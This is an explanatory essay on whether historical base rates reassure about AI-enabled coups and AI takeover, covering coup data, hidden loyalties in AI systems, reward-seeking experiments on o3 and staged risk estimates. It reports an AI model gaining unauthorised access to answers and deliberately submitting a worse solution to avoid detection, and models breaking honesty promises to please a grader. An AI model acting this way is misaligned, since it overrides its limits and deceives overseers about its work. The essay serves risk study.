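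The last requirement is an expiry date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside four leading companies, covers 16 February to 16 March. A new model, new tools or wider access can make the evidence obsolete before the expiry date, so a date alone isn't enough. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that developers specify which changes would require a new assessment and which results would show that the argument no longer holds.

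An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a necessary ability may hold for several new versions if the model is far from having that ability, but may fail within a few months if it is close. Cotra thinks it is now hard to put a confident limit on the risk even months ahead. An inability argument may then be enough to decide whether to use a particular model this month, but a company that needs two years to build reliable safeguards has to start while the argument still holds.

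## Coups in stable democracies, with and without AI

Most successful coups happen in poor countries, often ones that have had another coup recently. People in rich, long-established democracies therefore have good reason to expect that nobody will seize power in theirs by force. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could weaken that reason, because coups have always needed many people's help and AI might replace those people.

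### Where coups happen

The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) cites a study of 121 countries from 1950 to 1982, which found that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the wealthiest. Poverty and coups also seem to reinforce each other. A scholar who compiles data on coups calls this a coup trap in an article for The Conversation and describes Guinea-Bissau as a classic example.

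In late 2025, DW counted two coups and one foiled coup in Africa within eight weeks. The army deposed Madagascar's president in October after weeks of protests, and soldiers deposed Guinea-Bissau's in November. In Benin, soldiers announced a takeover on state television on 7 December, but the government regained full control a day later. News Arena (2026) counted 11 successful military takeovers in Africa since 2020. In Niger, whose rulers had taken power in a 2023 coup, mutinous soldiers attacked the presidential palace on 29 August 2026, but the attack failed.

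All four countries are poor, and three had experienced a successful coup within the previous 20 years. Benin had not had one since 1972, so a coup attempt does not require a recent successful coup. UNDP (2026) attributes the events of 2025 to both long-standing conditions and immediate triggers. Poverty helps to identify where coups are likely but is of little use in predicting when they will happen.

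### The income threshold

Przeworski and Limongi studied the fall of democracies, whether by coup or by other means, such as an elected leader becoming a dictator. Their data cover 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990. The table groups their results by income per person, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Income per person | Years of democracy | Democracies that fell | Risk per year |
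|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% |
| $4,001–7,000 | 341 | 4 | 1.2% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

The richest democracy that fell was Argentina, with an income of $6,055 per person in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level and none fell, while 39 of the 69 democracies in poorer countries did.

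The threshold is the income of the richest democracy that fell, so a perfect record above it was guaranteed. The evidence is the number of years democracies survived above it. Even if all 736 years were independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the risk would be 0.41% a year, or 4% over ten years.

A round figure such as $4,000 gives a fairer measure. Income was below $4,000 before 35 of the 39 falls, a sensitivity of 90%, and above it in 61% of the years without a fall. The risk of a fall above $4,000 was 0.42% a year, about a sixth of the average for all democracies. That is a large reduction, similar to the drop in the risk of a new outbreak of conflict after two years without violence.

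In Good Authority's *Why Turkey's authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (2016), the political scientist Jason Brownlee wrote that the rule had held for a quarter of a century after the data ended, and that Turkey might become the first exception. The Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* lists four exceptions: Russia in 2004, Venezuela in 2008, Thailand in 2014 and Turkey in 2016. The counts differ partly because Brownlee left out income from oil, which matters for Russia and Venezuela. His count also implies that Thailand was still below the income threshold in 2014, so whether Thailand is an exception depends on which income figures one uses.

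Of the four, only Thailand lost its democracy to a successful military coup, and it had already had one in 2006. The exceptions show that a high income doesn't guarantee that a democracy will survive. They are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a rich country without a recent coup is unlikely to have one. In *Why Democracies Survive*, Brownlee and Miao examined breakdowns between 1920 and 2019 and still found that rich democracies were very likely to survive, provided their wealth came from industry and not from oil or minerals.

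Something other than income may protect rich democracies. *Modernization* compares rich countries with poor ones, whereas *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* compares each country's income with its own average over time. The link between income and moves to or from democracy disappears in the second comparison. A country's history, institutions or other lasting features may make it both richer and more democratic. A forecaster can still use income as a marker of that protection, just as flu experts used subtype as a stand-in for immunity, but a country could lose the protection while staying rich.

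### How low the risk is in the United States

Treisman (2023) concludes from historical data in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* that democratic breakdown in the United States is extremely unlikely. A model described on Good Authority put the risk in 2016 below one in 3,000 a year. It estimated that the risk had been 78 times higher in Germany in 1932 and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972. Those multiples imply annual risks of under 3% and under 7%, respectively, about a year before each democracy fell.

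Przeworski later gave a far lower figure, putting the chance that either side in the United States would refuse to respect an election result at one in 1.8 million elections. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a post on a personal blog, objects that no data set could support such a number. It counts 1,076 years of democracy without a breakdown in countries that had already been democratic for 50 years. If every year was independent, the upper bound on the risk of a breakdown is about 0.3% a year. But the years come from only about 25 countries, and the blog's own rough estimate is 0.2% to 1%.

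The blog is right that Przeworski's figure is falsely precise. If his model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 0.3% per election, the total risk is about one in 33,000, which is more than 50 times his figure but still very low.

The older models were also based on what had preceded earlier breakdowns. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, published by the American teachers' union AFT, points out that the main risk factors in these models were low economic development and a recent transition to democracy. Neither applied to the United States when its democracy came under strain. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that earlier, more historical theories would have highlighted the danger. Both focus on elected leaders who weaken democracy from within, which can lead to autocracy without a coup.

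### Why a coup needs so many people

A coup can start with a small force, but it succeeds only if many other people go along. Other army units have to stay in their barracks, the police have to accept new orders, and civil servants have to keep the ministries running. In an established democracy, many of these people believe they should obey the elected government, and they expect their colleagues to believe the same. An officer who thinks the others will refuse has a strong reason to stay out of the plot.

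On 23 February 1981, Spanish officers seized the parliament in Madrid and sent tanks into Valencia. King Juan Carlos opposed them on television, most commanders stayed loyal, and the coup collapsed the next day. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were slow to act, 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

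Both countries were richer than Argentina was in 1975. The income rule would have correctly predicted that their democracies would survive, but coup attempts still happened, and the outcome depended on people who refused to help.

A coup can succeed when the people who could resist it don't, as in Thailand in 2006. According to *Why Building Democracy Is So Difficult* (The American Interest, 2006), the Thai middle class took to the streets in 1992 and forced the military back to its barracks, but in 2006 it silently supported the coup, and the king went along with it.

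The need for cooperation can make a coup very unlikely even if no single person's refusal is certain. Suppose a plot fails if any one of ten commanders resists. If they decide independently, the plot has a 35% chance of success when each has a 90% chance of standing aside, but only about a 0.1% chance when each has a 50% chance. Real commanders watch one another, though, so a plot that seems to be winning can gain support quickly.

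### How AI could take the place of cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. They think future systems that are more capable than humans across a broad range of tasks could enable a very small group, or even one person, to stage a coup in an established democracy. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, also discusses the argument in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

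One way is for a head of state or senior commander to openly and gradually replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure, but it would remove someone who could have refused an illegal order. If obedient systems ran eight of the ten units in the example above, and the other two commanders still had a 50% chance of standing aside, the plot's chance of success would rise from one in a thousand to one in four.

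The danger could also begin inside an AI company. Its leaders, or someone else with enough access, could build a hidden loyalty into an AI system that survives testing. If the armed forces and several ministries then bought that system, institutions meant to check one another would all depend on software that served the same person.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that a few people in a company or government might have exclusive access to AI systems far better than any others at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons development. These people could use the systems to accumulate power until a coup became possible, without first replacing many soldiers.

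The usual coup data would leave out some of these events. Powell and Thyne, who maintain one of the main data sets, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive. A president who used AI to stay in office illegally would not be removing the executive, and the head of an AI company who seized power would not be part of the state. A long record without coups by this definition is therefore weak evidence about the risk of either.

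Rulers have tried before to depend less on their own people, for instance by hiring foreign guards. But foreign troops still need pay, and they can go home or change sides. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe AI replacing people much more completely, which has no precedent.

### Objections and replies

Soldiers, police officers and civil servants are still human almost everywhere, so anyone plotting a coup in the near future would need them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that only part of the armed forces would have to be automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops did not intervene. This reply is only partly convincing. Those battalions won because others stood aside, but human soldiers might resist an automated force. That force would have to be strong enough to defeat or deter them, which probably means automating far more than the equivalent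 of a few battalions.

Other institutions would also have time to respond. Legislatures can put conditions on military AI, courts can rule against its misuse, and rival agencies can acquire systems of their own. Davidson and his co-authors think this may not be enough, since competition between countries could push armies to automate quickly and AI may improve very fast. A hidden loyalty would be especially hard to counter, because the institutions would not know it existed.

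Wealth and legitimacy may also protect democracies. Przeworski and Limongi suggest that people in rich countries have less to gain from a dictatorship, because extra income matters less to people who already have plenty, and that richer countries take longer to recover from a fight over power. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a student project, adds that soldiers have less reason to remove a leader whom voters can remove, and that coups bring sanctions and diplomatic isolation. Automating an army would leave most of these deterrents in place, because they have little to do with who carries out orders.

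AI could still weaken some of the protections that come with high income. A quick coup could destroy less wealth than a civil war. If AI systems came to produce most of a country's income, its government would also depend less on its citizens' work and taxes, as in an oil state. Przeworski and Limongi excluded countries that got at least half their income from oil, and Brownlee and Miao do not extend their optimism to wealth from oil or minerals. Their findings might therefore not apply to a country made rich by AI. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to apply the income threshold to such a country without new evidence.

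A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, with few people able to keep those systems under control. The systems might keep the power for themselves. This risk could deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would expose the country to both a human coup and an AI takeover.

### Proposed safeguards

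Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to set and enforce rules against using their systems for coups, to audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and to share access to their most capable models with several independent groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, to supervise the companies more closely, and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

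Many of these measures would recreate an obstacle that coup plotters face now, which is that people can refuse to take part. An AI system that reliably rejected illegal orders could be as hard to use in a coup as a loyal officer, although thousands of copies of one system would probably all respond the same way.

Buying from several suppliers helps only if their systems can stop one another. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 5% chance of having built a hidden loyalty into its systems. If a coup needed all three suppliers' systems, the risk would be about 0.01%. If any one supplier's systems could carry out a coup alone, the risk would be 14%, almost three times the risk with a single supplier.

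### When the old reassurance would stop applying

The reassurance holds up well for now on most of the five questions. A coup's need for cooperation from soldiers and officials is a plausible reason for stable democracies to be safe, and hundreds of years of democracy in dozens of countries fit that explanation. But those soldiers and officials were all human, so the cases don't vary in the respect that matters most for AI. AI doesn't yet seem able to replace their cooperation. If that changes, someone may well be looking for the opportunity, since anyone who wants to seize power has a reason to prefer subordinates who can't refuse.

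The reassurance would stop applying if a small group could take and hold a country's capital, and keep its government running, against the wishes of most soldiers and officials. Nothing publicly known in 2026 suggests that any established democracy is close to this. Armies use large numbers of drones, but people still supply, maintain and direct them.

The outcomes of the recent coup attempts also depended on people. Security and diplomatic sources quoted in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) said that Niger's presidential guard drove the mutineers back from the palace and recaptured an air base with Russian help. In Benin, the presidential guard and regional partners stopped the takeover.

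Exclusive access is closer to being visible. AI companies use powerful agents internally, and outsiders depend on those companies for much of what they know about the agents, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. A small group could therefore gain a large lead before the public knew, though this doesn't suggest that anyone is planning a coup.

Some steps toward a coup using AI would give much more warning than others. An army needs years to buy and deploy autonomous weapons, and legislators can follow the budgets. But a software update could take only a day to change whose orders those weapons obey, and a loyalty hidden in the software might give no warning. Legislators therefore need to know who can change the software, as well as how many machines the army owns.

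A rich democracy can reasonably rely on the historical record of coups when judging whether its generals will seize power next year. But the record is a poor guide to whether the country should sign a 20-year contract for an autonomous force under one person's control, because that force would replace the people whose refusal to take part has kept coups rare in rich democracies.

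## AI takeover judged unlikely because AI has no drive to dominate and no precedent

In an AI takeover, AI systems themselves would end up in control, against the wishes of the people who built them. This differs from a coup in which a person uses AI to gain power. Many people find a takeover far-fetched. They argue that AI has no drive to dominate, that no technology has ever caused a catastrophe of that kind, and that wiping out humanity would require several difficult things at once.

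### Whether only evolution can create a wish for power

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence is only a means of reaching goals and "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They think people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our ancestors gain status and have children. In their account, animals get their goals from natural selection, which favours a survival instinct. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop that instinct, and people can choose the systems' goals.

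Other species provide some support. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues similarly in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He adds that a machine that did want power would need people to build its processors and supply its electricity. He also doubts that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful system would put it in charge of everything without testing it.

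These arguments refute the claim that a superintelligent machine would want to rule us because it was superintelligent. To be reassuring, they would also have to show that a wish for power can't arise without natural selection. The animal evidence can't show this, because every animal evolved, including those that don't seek dominance. Among animals, natural selection therefore has a sensitivity of 100% as a precondition for the drive to dominate, but a specificity of zero.

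The usual reply to LeCun and Zador is that an AI system might seek power without any instinct to do so, because power is useful for many goals. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. For example, a system told to cure a disease could do more research with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a version of this reply in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will see a need to survive.

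Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* objects that this reasoning still treats AI too much like an evolved organism. Developers can make a system's goals conditional and keep them under outside control. A system whose goal is to finish a task only as long as its user wants it finished gains nothing by resisting shutdown.

The objection is partly right. A system won't necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful, and a system whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday would gain little from controlling a country. But the objection assumes that developers can give a system the goals they intend, and current training methods don't guarantee that.

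### What training can select for

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This resembles natural selection closely enough that *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average value of a trait.

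One of its simulations shows how a trait can spread when nobody rewards it. Rewards depended only on a hidden quality of each action, but actions could also have a trait that was correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. When none of the available actions had the trait, its frequency could not change.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers show some trait, and that these answers score 0.6 on average while the rest average 0.5. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores, the trait's share rises to 23% after one round and 61% after ten. This example shows that selection without evolution can produce traits that developers didn't ask for. A wish for power could spread this way only if it was already present to some degree and went with high scores, and the example doesn't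 show that either is true.

Models also compete with one another, since companies keep and copy those that do well. *The Selfish Machine* discusses safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's view that AI undergoes selection in this sense too. Such selection need not favour selfishness. Breeders made dogs tamer than wolves, and customers may likewise prefer obedient models.

The best evidence from 2026 concerns a different unwanted aim, pleasing the grader. This aim is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the right thing, a model that seeks high scores behaves the same as one that pursues its developers' goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing models' beliefs about the grader.

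The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents claiming the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

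| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar average trend across 14 coding tests, where the supposed preferences were about trivial matters such as the style of quotation marks. Over the same run, the models' choices between user and developer preferences changed comparatively little, which suggests that training had specifically made them more sensitive to the grader.

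Reward-seeking may become more common as developers train models on a wider range of tasks, because the rule "do whatever the grader rewards" works on all of them, while a habit suited to one kind of task helps only there. *Physics of RL* predicts this using a simplified mathematical model, and *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) predicts the same effect when the amount of computing is held fixed. Both predictions are theoretical, and the o3 experiment didn't test the effect of task variety.

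A model that seeks reward is not necessarily seeking power. The measure used by Højmark and colleagues also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. Safety training might have changed the results.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* explains why reward-seeking models should be easier to defend against than models that secretly plan for the long term. Each running copy generally cares only about the reward for its own current actions, so the copies have no common goal to conspire for, and many would be satisfied with little. Redwood still expects an enormous risk of losing control if such systems become far more capable than people. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that these motives will arise.

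The o3 results therefore contradict the claim that AI will serve whatever goals we set, but they aren't evidence of a drive to dominate. Pinker's observation that no program had made a move towards taking over its lab is also less reassuring now than when he wrote it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The cheating was minor, but nobody had asked the model to conceal it.

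### No technology has caused such a catastrophe

Even if training can give an AI unwanted aims, history might be a reason to doubt that the result would be catastrophic. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt looked for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, and found five wars, eight famines and four epidemics. Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that kill 10% of the population, he estimates a rate of about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years.

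No technology was the direct cause of any of these events. Steinhardt concludes that being a new technology can't by itself put the risk from AI far above the base rate, because people have invented many technologies without such a result. This is a fair answer to anyone who fears AI only because it is new and powerful. But it is less conclusive because it depends on how deaths are classified. Those in the world wars are attributed to war, although modern weapons and factories made killing on that scale possible.

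Steinhardt then found that many past catastrophes were caused either by organisms that copied themselves and adapted, such as new diseases, or by coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt to new data, and developers may be able to train them to coordinate in very large groups. Few earlier technologies could do any of this. He therefore expects, based on his own judgment, that AI will add another 10 percentage points to the 5% risk over 25 years that he estimated from historical data.

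The extinction of other species makes AI look more dangerous. A species normally has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year, which would remove about 4% of species in 40,000 years. But between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34% of mammals disappeared. The researchers Steinhardt relies on think humans were the main cause in many regions and climate change contributed. Humans were a new and adaptable predator, and many of their victims had evolved no defences.

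In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff compared many such reference classes (groups of past cases used to estimate a new risk). He wanted a starting estimate of the risk from AI systems with superhuman general abilities. The table gives some of his fifty-year figures.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
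| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of killing everyone | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

His average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combined the classes. His estimates of the share of human resources that AI would control were much higher, between 5% and 60%. People might benefit from some of that control, so these figures don't measure the risk of a disaster. But they suggest that a low chance of extinction is weak evidence that humans would stay in charge.

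The row on earlier inventions quantifies the no-precedent argument. No invention has caused human extinction, but an estimate of zero would be far too confident. Freitas-Groff uses a standard assumption equivalent to adding half a disaster and half a non-disaster to the record. After n inventions without a disaster, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5/(n + 1). He gets 0.6% by counting individual inventions and 6% by counting broad categories, which implies about 81 inventions and about seven categories. Grouping the same history differently therefore changes the estimate tenfold.

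Humanity's survival so far is also flawed evidence, because nobody would be left to observe an extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same flaw in the particle-collider argument. Steinhardt's data largely avoid this problem because people survived the events he studied. The fact that no technology has directly killed 1% of humanity is therefore real evidence, though it comes from technologies that could not pursue goals or copy themselves.

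The best reference class depends on the system and the period. Current AI products are a sensible comparison for a slightly improved chatbot due for release next month. The arrival of a more capable species is a closer comparison for a future system that can plan better than people, but it is also flawed. Species competed for food and territory over thousands of years, and none of the species that humans displaced had designed, tested or trained humans, whereas people do all three with AI systems.

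Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that existential risk from AI has no useful reference class. Animal extinctions, past accidents and the industrial revolution, they say, are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters also lack a reliable theory like the physics that connects an asteroid's size to the damage it would do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider the probability estimates guesswork presented as numbers.

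A forecaster's track record also can't show whose guess is better. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who knows it too but never forecasts below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. Under the logarithmic score, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

They use this argument mainly against restrictions on AI development. They say that those who want to limit people's freedom must justify their estimates, which is a defensible view about who owes the public an explanation but isn't evidence that the risk is low. They leave out the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty also undermines confidence that restrictions are unnecessary. If no comparison class supports a usable probability, an estimate of 10%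 is poorly supported, and so is the claim that AI won't cause a catastrophe because no technology has.

Narayanan and Kapoor may go too far in dismissing the comparisons altogether. Freitas-Groff's exercise shows which assumptions lead to a risk of 0.1% and which lead to 5%, though it can't establish which figure is right. He also found that most of his classes don't support odds of extinction above one in two.

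### Whether extinction requires too much at once

A team at RAND, an American research organisation, studied what AI would need in order to kill everyone. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. It then tried to prove itself wrong with three scenarios:

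- **Nuclear war:** launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction like this.
- **Engineered diseases:** a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but AI would also have to find and kill isolated groups. The team could not rule this out.
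- **Deliberate heating of the planet:** a few hundred million tonnes of especially powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND's report called the heating scenario a "true extinction threat", though it was unclear how AI would cause it. The study is therefore less reassuring than its starting hypothesis.

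The team also identified four things AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He adds that someone could plausibly create AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. His team asked whether AI could succeed and did not estimate whether it would try.

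The study is good evidence that nobody will cause human extinction by accident through these three routes, but much weaker evidence against a takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that those who seize power seldom kill everyone. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its nine million people. An AI system that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

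The Dutch example makes conquest look too easy, because it leaves out the German army that had already invaded. But the general objection holds, because RAND's fourth requirement, that AI must manage without people, doesn't apply to a takeover in which people keep working in the power stations. The group also objects that RAND considered only three methods and a more capable system might find others. RAND acknowledged that combining methods could make extinction more likely. For example, a disease would not need to kill almost everyone if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where survivors had gathered.

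### When multiplying probabilities misleads

Any list of requirements invites people to estimate the probability of each one and multiply. If each of RAND's four requirements had a 10% chance of being met, the product would be one in 10,000. The general rule for three stages is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

This rule is always valid, but the forecaster has to estimate each stage's probability assuming that the earlier stages have already happened. Judging each stage separately can give a badly wrong answer.

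Suppose there is a 10% chance that future AI will be extremely capable. An extremely capable AI would have a 90% chance of meeting each of RAND's last three requirements, and a less capable one only a 1% chance. Each requirement then has a 9.9% chance of being met overall, and multiplying the three gives about 0.1%. But the chance that AI meets all three is about 7.3%, because the same advance in capability would make all of them likely.

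Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made the best-known staged estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, given the ones before it:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically at an advanced level becomes feasible | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
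| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of almost all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six steps gives about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities and making the last step certain would raise the result to 13%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

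Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls the misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". In his example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. One success doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so Silver should have assigned higher probabilities to the later stages.

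Carlsmith's method is less prone to this mistake because he made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps. Still, people find it hard to fully imagine a world in which four unlikely things have already happened. Multiplying his estimates also gives the risk from only the path he described, so he would have to add the risk from any other path. Forecasters can also make the opposite error, since support theory predicts that those who describe many separate routes in detail may give them too much probability in total.

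In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would save humanity from AI and name four layers of protection: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful systems have goals that lead them to spare humanity, or people can detect and disable the dangerous ones. Disaster requires all four layers to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. At 90% each, the risk is 0.01%, and at 10% each, it is about 66%.

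Seemingly small disagreements about each layer therefore lead to estimates that differ by a factor of more than 6,000. Cappelen and colleagues conclude the risk is at least 5%, because they find 90% confidence in every layer unreasonable. Their estimate covers a few thousand years and includes outcomes in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices, so it can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's.

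The framing is useful because it makes optimists say what they expect will prevent a disaster. It can also hide the possibility that several safeguards fail for the same reason. Intense competition between countries could both prevent a ban and lead companies to neglect oversight, so a forecaster who has assumed that the ban failed should be less confident that oversight will work.

### What forecasters' records can show

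The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting events such as elections and wars. They spent months trying to persuade one another. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and a quarter giving 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report these figures, note that few participants changed their minds.

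The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the near-term questions in 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the AI experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

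The superforecasters were not necessarily as wrong about extinction. Their 0.38% can be treated as the chance that very powerful AI arrives by 2100 multiplied by the chance that it then causes extinction. Learning that its arrival was certain would only double their estimate, to 0.76%, if they had put the chance of arrival at 50%, but would raise it to 3.8%, above the experts' median, if they had put that chance at 10%.

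The speed of AI's progress in mathematics is weak evidence about the other part of the estimate, which depends on the aims of AI systems and how well people control them. Rapid progress could raise that part too, by leaving less time to prepare, but the Olympiad question didn't measure this. The scoring is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts that relied on AI developing slowly, but a much weaker reason to distrust forecasts that relied on people keeping control.

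### The range of views in late 2026

Experts still disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates including 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Hinton. LeCun considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton described such figures as wild guesses. Some estimates refer to extinction and others to the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a catastrophe.

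Paul Christiano helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. Forbes Australia reported that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for being helpful, and that models are learning to game the grading. The o3 results support part of this concern, but they can't support his three-year estimate.

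Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan took a different position the same month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence. Their view doesn't depend on AI having no drive to dominate or on a takeover having no precedent, so evidence of reward-seeking weakens it less than it weakens LeCun and Zador's.

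### The five questions applied

| Question | No drive to dominate | No precedent | Extinction requires too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a mechanism? | Evolution can create the drive, but nothing shows that only evolution can | No, only a past regularity | Yes for extinction, but much less for a takeover |
| How many and how varied are the past cases? | Many animals, all of which evolved | Many technologies, almost none able to copy themselves or pursue goals | No human extinctions |
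| Are there substitute routes? | Training, or a person who gives AI the goal | Those that made epidemics and wars catastrophic | Taking control first, or combining methods |
| Is an actor looking for one? | People who want to misuse AI | The same people, and AI itself if it has harmful aims | Yes, since RAND's scenarios assume an actor who wants extinction |
| Can anyone see the condition in time? | Often not, because a model may behave well only to score well | No, because the first precedent would be the catastrophe itself | Partly, since factories are visible but deception isn't |

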